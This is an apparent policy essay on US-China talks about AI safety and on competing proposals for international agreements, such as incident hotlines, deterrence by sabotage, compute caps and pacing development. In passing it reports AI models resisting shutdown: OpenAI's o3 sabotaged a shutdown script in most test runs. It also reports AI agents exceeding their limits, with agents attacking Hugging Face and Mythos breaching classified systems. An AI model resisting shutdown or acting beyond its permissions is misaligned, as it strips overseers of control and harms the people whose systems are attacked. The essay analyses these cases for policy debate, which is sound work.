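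The problem is worse because the same few people handle every major subject. Bessent leads the talks with China on both trade and AI, and he also had a say in what happened to Anthropic's models. But a full agenda doesn't rule out a new subject. Washington was busier in 2026 than in 2025 because it was also fighting Iran, and AI was still added to the agenda.

### Lobbying

Companies have influenced American AI policy. Trump's first two senior advisers on AI, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had been technology investors. Both have stepped down, but Sacks still advises the president, as does Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who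 oppose strict AI rules.

There is much less evidence that companies lobbied against talks with China. A hotline would place almost no burden on them, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the Security Council for a way to warn other countries of AI dangers. OpenAI has also urged lawmakers to give the American testing centre more money.

Lobbying probably affects the talks indirectly. American companies have no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and Triolo thinks both governments would need such a duty in place before their channel could work. Industry groups that resist regulation at home therefore weaken the channel, even if they support it. They have also argued for years that strict rules would help China win, and Trump now gives the same reason for rejecting regulation.

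### Experts who disagree, and evidence that comes late

Officials who ask experts how dangerous AI is, and when it will become dangerous, get very different answers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, half a year before the Geneva talks. Taken together, the researchers forecast an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a survey one year earlier. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

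A minister could use these results to justify either an emergency meeting or leaving the matter to a successor. Leaving it is easier, because nobody gets blamed for failing to prevent a disaster that many experts thought unlikely, but a minister who pushes for costly precautions will have to answer for them if nothing happens.

Waiting for the experts to agree is also risky. In July 2026 the UN scientific panel warned that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but may get clear proof only when they can no longer do much about it, according to a press release quoted by Xinhua. For example, an attack would be the clearest proof that a model can help terrorists make a biological weapon.

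The events of 2026 show that evidence can also come early enough to be useful. Mythos demonstrated what AI could do to computer networks before anyone was known to have caused a catastrophe with it. OpenAI's agents damaged Hugging Face, but far less than an attack on a power grid would have damaged a country. American and Chinese officials were discussing AI 71 days after the break-in began. Small accidents and alarming test results can therefore partly solve the panel's problem, as long as companies disclose them. They help less with dangers that come without such warnings.

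### How China handles AI safety

Six Chinese bodies sent officials to Geneva in 2024, and responsibility for AI is still divided. The Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces most of the rules for AI services offered to the public. It is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs. The industry ministry and the state planning commission promote AI in the economy, the science ministry deals with research and its ethics, and the foreign ministry speaks for China at the UN. Vice Premier He Lifeng, however, leads the talks with Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold economic and trade talks in New York* describes him as China's lead person for economic and trade affairs with the United States.

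AI safety rose in Chinese official documents well before the talks resumed:

- In July 2024, two months after Geneva, the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage that also dealt with food and drug safety.
- In February 2025 the government's revised emergency plan listed AI among the risks to prepare for.
- That April, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.
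- In September 2025 a new version of the national AI safety framework added a principle on preventing loss of control.
- An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, put the monitoring of AI risks into national legislation.

These documents are weaker evidence than they look, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A call for AI *anquan* can refer to a model that escapes human control, a data leak or a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party. According to *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* in The Week, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing worries more about AI helping to start a mass movement against the party than about people losing control of AI. He says Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, think AI that improves itself beyond human control is a long way off.

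This fits what happened in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to four people who were there and spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Sullivan thinks China naturally suspects a trap when Americans propose limits on a technology. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in advanced AI as they claimed. He says Chinese engineers follow American work closely and many were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Both accounts come from the American side, but they are compatible, because Chinese engineers could take advanced AI seriously even if their diplomats had instructions to talk about chips.

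Those instructions are the main limit on China's negotiators. An American delegate may go beyond official policy and have to backtrack later, but a Chinese diplomat is unlikely to accept a definition or deadline that the party leadership has not approved. Responsibility is also divided. If He promised that Chinese companies would report incidents within a day, the Cyberspace Administration or another regulator would have to enforce that. He is senior enough to ask a regulator to do so, but his experience is in economic policy.

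Beijing probably took Mythos seriously because it was a familiar kind of threat. A rival's model that can break into banks and hospitals is a national security problem, even to an official who thinks runaway AI is science fiction. The Standard's *Algorithmic brinkmanship*, a Hong Kong editorial, reports that Chinese cybersecurity authorities believe American models are already part of cyber operations against China's critical infrastructure, but it names no official and gives no example. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran.

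Most of the Chinese documents date from 2024 and 2025, when the two governments were not talking, so a lack of Chinese interest is a poor explanation for the silence, at least after Trump took office. Sullivan's account, that the new administration chose not to continue the dialogue, fits the dates better.

### Three possible causes of the change

The order of events helps to separate the explanations for the change in 2026.

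| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The trade truce takes effect |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| Early May 2026 | American officials explore an emergency channel with China |
| Mid-May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold talks on AI |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| Early to mid-September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning; the company's chief executive calls for slower development |
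| 20 September 2026 | The first official session on AI since Geneva |
| 29 September to 4 October 2026 | Trump announces a voluntary accord with AI companies and a Super Intelligence Force |

#### Models and incidents

Mythos is the explanation that best fits the timing. In the week of the Beijing summit, officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm about the model had prompted the quiet discussions of an emergency channel. Sullivan, who had no reason to flatter the Trump administration, also said its attitude had changed "in the past few weeks".

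The attack on Hugging Face came two months after the decision to talk, so it cannot explain that decision or the idea of a channel. It may have made officials keep to their plan, and it gave them something specific to discuss. Triolo expects an agent breaking into foreign websites to be one of the events that trigger a notification.

#### Warnings from the laboratories

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public warning about the risk of human extinction from AI in May 2023, six months before Biden and Xi discussed AI in Woodside. The warning may have helped prompt that discussion, but it did not keep the dialogue going in 2025, so such warnings are not enough by themselves.

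The events of September 2026 fit the American domestic response better, because they came after the presidents had agreed to talk. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after the Anthropic researcher resigned, and the accord and the new task force followed within about a month. But OpenAI was disclosing new incidents at the same time, so the effect of the resignation can't be isolated. In the same month, laboratory leaders were also saying that the worst outcomes could be avoided only with some Chinese cooperation, which made it easier for Trump to discuss the subject with Xi.

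In another warning, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves, VOA reports. A Democratic member of Congress responded by calling for a ban on superintelligence, but neither government is known to have changed its plans.

#### The trade truce

Better trade relations were evidently not enough to start talks on AI. The truce had been in force for about five months when Anthropic announced Mythos, and it had led to none. China's account of the presidents' meeting in Busan in October 2025 listed AI among subjects for possible cooperation, along with money laundering and infectious diseases, but nothing is known to have come of it.

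They may still have been necessary. Because of the truce, Trump already had a visit to Beijing planned for May, and Bessent and He were in regular contact. Alarm about Mythos could turn into an agreement within weeks because a summit and two negotiators were available. If Anthropic had announced the same model in April 2025, during the tariff fight, an AI hotline would have been much harder to arrange.

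The most likely explanation is that Mythos gave the two governments a reason to talk and the truce gave them an opportunity. It may also have helped that governments need something to announce at summits and a dialogue is easy to agree to. This account relies on a single case and on what officials told reporters, and records of the preparations could change it.

The change also came from the two presidents, and attention that depends on them can disappear quickly. In the week of the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

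### What changed besides the announcements

Attention is easy to see in speeches and summits. It is harder to find in offices, budgets and legal duties.

| Subject | In place by early December 2026 | Announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| American testing budget | $10 million a year, unchanged, plus a temporary loan | $20 million a year in a House bill; its sponsor thinks $100 million necessary |
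| American testing centre | Acting director; no public reports on models since June | Possible move out of its parent agency |
| American coordination | Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton | Report due within 120 days |
| Reporting of AI incidents | No general federal duty | The force is to review existing arrangements |
| Oversight of companies | Voluntary accord | No stated method of monitoring it |
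| US–China dialogue | Bessent and He in charge; no known full-time staff | Rules for the incident channel |
| Chinese institutions | Rules from 2024 and 2025; no known new office or budget for the dialogue | Closer coordination on AI safety with Washington |

The largest change in Washington is the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. AFP notes that Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The force must examine AI's risks and opportunities and consider how the government could respond better to incidents under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The 120 days, counted from Trump's announcement,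 end on 1 February 2027.

The force's stated task is to keep the United States ahead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump's announcement does not mention talks with China. An intelligence chief could help judge whether a Chinese alert was genuine, but Beijing may hesitate to send details of its accidents to a government whose head of intelligence runs its AI policy.

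The testing centre's position is uncertain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that companies dislike, while others hope the centre will gain money and influence. A shorter route from the testers to the president would help the incident channel, but China would have more reason to doubt the testers' findings if it thought politicians had edited them.

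Beijing has changed even less in public. Its main documents on AI safety came before the May summit, and it has not named any technical officials who would work with the Americans. Chinese budgets and appointments are often secret, so the government may have made changes it has not announced. Beijing, like Washington, probably added AI to the work of its existing trade negotiators.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between Washington and Beijing allow, VOA reports. He may be right about joint limits, but either government could hire technical staff for the incident channel and require its own companies to report serious accidents without the other's agreement.

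## Should the great powers make an agreement on AI, and of what kind?

Officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether the United States and China should make a binding agreement on AI in addition to their domestic measures. Their proposals range from no international limits to a worldwide ban on training more capable models.

### Stay ahead and avoid limits

The Trump administration wants to keep the American lead over China and opposes international rules that would slow American companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026 and that Trump refused.

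*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest case for this position. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They think China wants arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home and the Communist Party to prevent its enforcement in China. They also think China is behind in models and chips, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. Finally, they argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign.

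Dodge and Hochberg instead propose denying China and its partners chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and trained engineers, and developing American AI as fast as possible. They estimate that the West's hardware advantages will last five to ten years. They disclose in a footnote that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing that estimate, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it. The administration has not followed such advice consistently, since it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

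A lead over China does not protect Americans from an American model that misbehaves. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Developing AI as fast as possible leaves less time to correct such behaviour. Dodge and Hochberg can reply that a treaty only Americans obeyed would move the danger to China, where Washington has no say over safeguards. This is a good argument against a one-sided treaty, but a weak one if Washington could check China's compliance.

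### Agree on small ways to reduce risk

Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison set out an early version of this position in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, a month before Biden and Xi met in Woodside. They wanted the two presidents to discuss privately how each saw the dangers of AI and what he was doing about them. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise both governments.

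Former officials and security institutes now propose that the great powers warn each other about incidents, share testing methods and keep nuclear weapons under human control. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché in Beijing, described talking to China as "self-preservation". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, expected no treaty from the September session. It still wanted the two sides to share their worries about losing control of AI and start discussing how to moderate the speed of its development.

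These steps are easy to accept because none requires either country to slow down or admit inspectors, but that also limits what they can prevent. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out that incident reporting helps only after something has gone wrong. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, a prompt call would help the other country prepare its hospitals, but the virus would already be spreading. Abiri therefore wants the two governments to move on to discussing what developers should have to do before they release a powerful system.

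Supporters reply that nothing stronger is available for now, and that a warning line does little harm even if the other side misuses it. That is true as long as governments don't treat the line as sufficient, but a minister who can point to a hotline may find it easier to postpone other measures.

### Threaten to sabotage dangerous projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They fear that a state might use superintelligence to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger the rivals, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction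 (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes the situation between the powers.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would begin by reading a laboratory's messages. Insiders or hackers would then secretly spoil its training runs, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants would follow. Missile strikes would come after that, though Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary.

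To keep such a standoff stable, each side would have to know in advance what steps the other would take, and build its data centres far from cities. Rivals would also need enough access to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. The proposal includes an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. This is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other.

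Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They also reject a crash American programme to build superintelligence, because satellites could easily see the site and China would not wait for the Americans to finish.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage would probably slow AI without stopping it, and might start a war. If laboratories became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a parallel, supports the first objection. It destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. A government would also have to judge when a rival's project had become dangerous, which would be hard even for inspectors whom the owner had let in. A laboratory whose training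 run failed for ordinary reasons might suspect an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states will consider sabotage anyway, so they should make its limits clear beforehand. They expect the standoff to be temporary and to give both sides a reason to accept inspections, which would reduce the risk of mistaken attacks. But most of what would keep the standoff stable, including the promise not to fortify data centres, would need negotiation, so deterrence is only partly an alternative to an agreement.

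### Slow or stop frontier development

#### A halt now

For several years, researchers have drafted treaties to stop AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed recent draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

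Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council. Nobody could train a model using more than 10^24 operations, and any training run above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, but nobody could train another model that large. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. It could impose sanctions on countries that refused, and disrupt their projects if necessary. The halt might last for decades.

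Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, cost industry money, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants to prohibit only superintelligence and let other AI development continue. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he cites a British bill of September 2026 and an open letter of October 2025 whose signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* makes a similar case on the grounds that nobody has a technical way to control systems vastly more capable than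 people.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, would restrict less, because it would forbid particular dangers while letting general development continue. In it, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of things AI must never do. One of their examples is a system copying itself without human permission. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on such a list.

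#### A slower pace, or the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that they wanted to prepare for later coordination and did not ask for a change of pace now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also says that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Someone who opposes any slowdown today could therefore have signed it. Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague.

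OpenAI had taken a similar position in June, when it called for an international organization that could slow frontier development "when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that companies "may have to pace" development so that society could adapt.

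Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to slow down now, though not to stop training. His main reason is that AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His plan has three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
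3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei also wants to keep China behind in AI. He supports restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An Anthropic policy paper from May calls it "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments (quoted in Backer, 2026). Amodei therefore shares the Trump administration's goal but disagrees with it about how fast AI should be developed.

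| Proposal | Date | Slow down now? | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty for a compute cap | 2023 | Yes, a halt | Global moratorium on dangerous development |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Yes, a halt | No training above 10^24 operations |
| Miotti | September 2026 | Only work on superintelligence stops | International ban |
| Red-lines call | September 2025 | No | Bans on specified dangers by the end of 2026 |
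| OpenAI | June 2026 | Only when needed | An international body able to slow development |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | No | Tools for slowing down later |
| Amodei | September and November 2026 | Yes, but no pause | Evaluators, speed limits, coordination |

Trump's refusal and China's reaction were both obstacles to Amodei's plan. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times as calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He would stress what both countries could lose. Miotti objects that a slower route to superintelligence leads to the same outcome. Some readers suspected the plan was a marketing exercise, because Anthropic was preparing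 to sell shares to the public.

Amodei replies that extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause. Models then were too simple to study for deception or loss of control, but today's show many of the faults researchers want to understand. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not exist. They want a finished text ready in case governments change their minds, and describe stages that would lead up to it. Both plans depend on monitoring that has not been proven to work.

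### Govern through institutions open to all

Frontier AI could harm people in countries that had no say in building it, so some governments want rules that every country helps to write. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders back it, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The leaders want mandatory testing before release and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses an agreed threshold. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the proposal.

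China also says it wants the UN to lead, but puts more weight on access to AI. Xi said in July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran. Many developing countries agree with him about access but don't all want the same rules. India, for example, prefers a flexible system that adapts to local needs.

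Most governments that sign such appeals do not control the technology. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22 signatories. China's absence weakens its claim to want UN-led governance, though China may have objected to the wording or the sponsors. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China favours international bodies mainly to write their rules.

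Supporters can reply that smaller countries have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every leading chip factory needs, and Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips and memory. The Korea Times suggests that such middle powers pool their resources. Most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never had a bomb either, yet its inspections reach nearly every country. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, welcomed the leaders' appeals but said the situation required practical solutions.

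Some scholars would involve fewer parties instead. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they consider traditional arms control a poor fit for human-level AI. One alternative they propose is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. But even a deal between the two strongest powers would soon need other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in about two years. Universal rules may therefore be more useful after an agreement between the powers than as a substitute for one.

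### How likely is a catastrophe?

Several people who helped create modern AI give high estimates of the risk that it causes a catastrophe. The Korea Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Dario Amodei's of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilization-scale disaster. These estimates are for different events, and there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds.

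Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times that limit. But the physicists could calculate their risk, which they found to be below Compton's limit, while AI researchers cannot calculate the risk from AI.

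The evidence is better for disasters short of extinction. Persuasion reports that the head of the American National Security Agency said Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. This is a good reason to agree on testing and warnings, but it does not show that extinction is likely.

People with similar estimates of the danger still reach different conclusions. Scher and colleagues want a halt at a 10 per cent risk. Amodei puts the risk at up to 25 per cent but opposes a halt, because he thinks careful developers can reduce it and fears that China would build powerful AI first. Dodge and Hochberg also take misbehaving models seriously. Agreeing on the size of the danger would therefore not settle the dispute while people disagree about what China would do.

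### Would China comply?

Dodge and Hochberg compare China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. The victors of the First World War knew Germany was rearming but lacked the will to stop it, so better inspections would not have helped.

The Soviet Union's record of complying with arms treaties is mixed. It kept a huge biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that had no inspectors. It also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had inspectors, it destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States. The United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty and withdrew from it in 2019. The Soviet Union's worst cheating was where it was hardest to catch, which suggests that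 compliance depends partly on how well the other side can check.

China's own record is mixed as well:

- It has admitted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- It promised in the early 1990s to follow international guidelines on missile exports, but in 1993 Washington imposed sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan.
- It bought only about 58 per cent of the American exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, partly because of the pandemic.
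- The United States accused it in February 2026 of a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denies.

China, too, has reason to distrust the United States, which lawfully withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 when it wanted missile defences.

Getting China to sign may be the larger problem. It has refused limits on its nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The United States now refuses nuclear agreements that don't cover China's build-up. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said after New START expired that Washington would not accept unequal constraints, according to a summary by the Center for Global Security Research (2026). If both governments took the same approach to AI, the United States would insist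 that any limits also apply to China, which would refuse them while it was behind.

Dodge and Hochberg believe China will join an agreement only if it expects an advantage. Most states behave that way. Avoiding an American accident could count as an advantage for China.

### Does a lead buy enough time?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By these figures, the American lead in models would provide a quarter to half of the time Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from Chinese restraint or a longer lead.

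Chip controls could lengthen it. CNAS (2025), a July report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends enforcing them more strictly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, argues that without the controls the first cluster of a million AI chips might have been built in China. Its *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a Tencent manager who called the chip shortage his most severe problem. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* agrees that the controls have slowed China, but argues that they only delay its getting very powerful AI. DeepSeek, for example, got strong results from few chips when it developed R1.

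These views are compatible, and a delay of a few years would be enough for Amodei's purpose. But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to proceed more carefully, whereas Dodge and Hochberg would use it to go faster.

It is also unclear what the leader would win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief that whoever first reaches human-level AI gains a decisive advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. He still accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. If he is right about the limits of a lead, an undetected violation would do less damage, and governments could accept an agreement with imperfect checks.

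### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Opponents and supporters of binding limits often both believe that small agreements grow into larger ones. The R Street Institute fears that talks with China will end in enforceable rules, while The Korea Times hopes that voluntary pledges will lead to binding law and an international enforcement body.

| First step | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
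| Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | SALT, 1972 | Verified limits after nine years |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Binding cuts agreed after two years |
| US–Soviet exchange of data on chemical weapons, 1989 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Ban with inspections |
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Kyoto, 1997, and Paris, 2015 | Global emissions kept rising |
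| US–China maritime consultations, 1998 | More consultations | No limits on either navy |
| Obama–Xi accord on cybertheft, 2015 | Mutual accusations | No verified limit |

The successful cases do not prove that the first step caused the later ones. Satellites helped make SALT possible, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers into taking arms control more seriously. A small step can also reduce the pressure for a larger one. The 1963 treaty moved testing underground, which ended most of the radioactive fallout that had driven much of the public protest. Both superpowers then carried out more nuclear tests than they had before it.

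The ozone agreements are the most encouraging precedent. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and only a few companies made most of the chemicals responsible. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* similarly counts about two dozen frontier AI laboratories in the United States and China, and argues that this is few enough for governments to set rules before commercial ties become too entrenched. But chemical companies could replace the products they gave up, while nobody has a safe substitute for the most capable AI.

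Speed is another problem, since the nuclear powers took nine years to get from the hotline to SALT. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He may be wrong about the date, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in making the technology sound powerful. But if he is even roughly right, agreements reached as slowly as the nuclear ones would come too late.

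Some small steps prepare for larger ones better than others. The Korea Times cites the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent, but only the unwritten understanding in Shenzhen has followed it in two years. A shared record of incidents would give both governments evidence of how often developers lose control of their systems. Common tests would be more useful, because any future limit on dangerous abilities needs an agreed way to measure them. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark. Americans who oppose binding limits therefore have more reason to worry about a joint test than about another presidential statement on human control.
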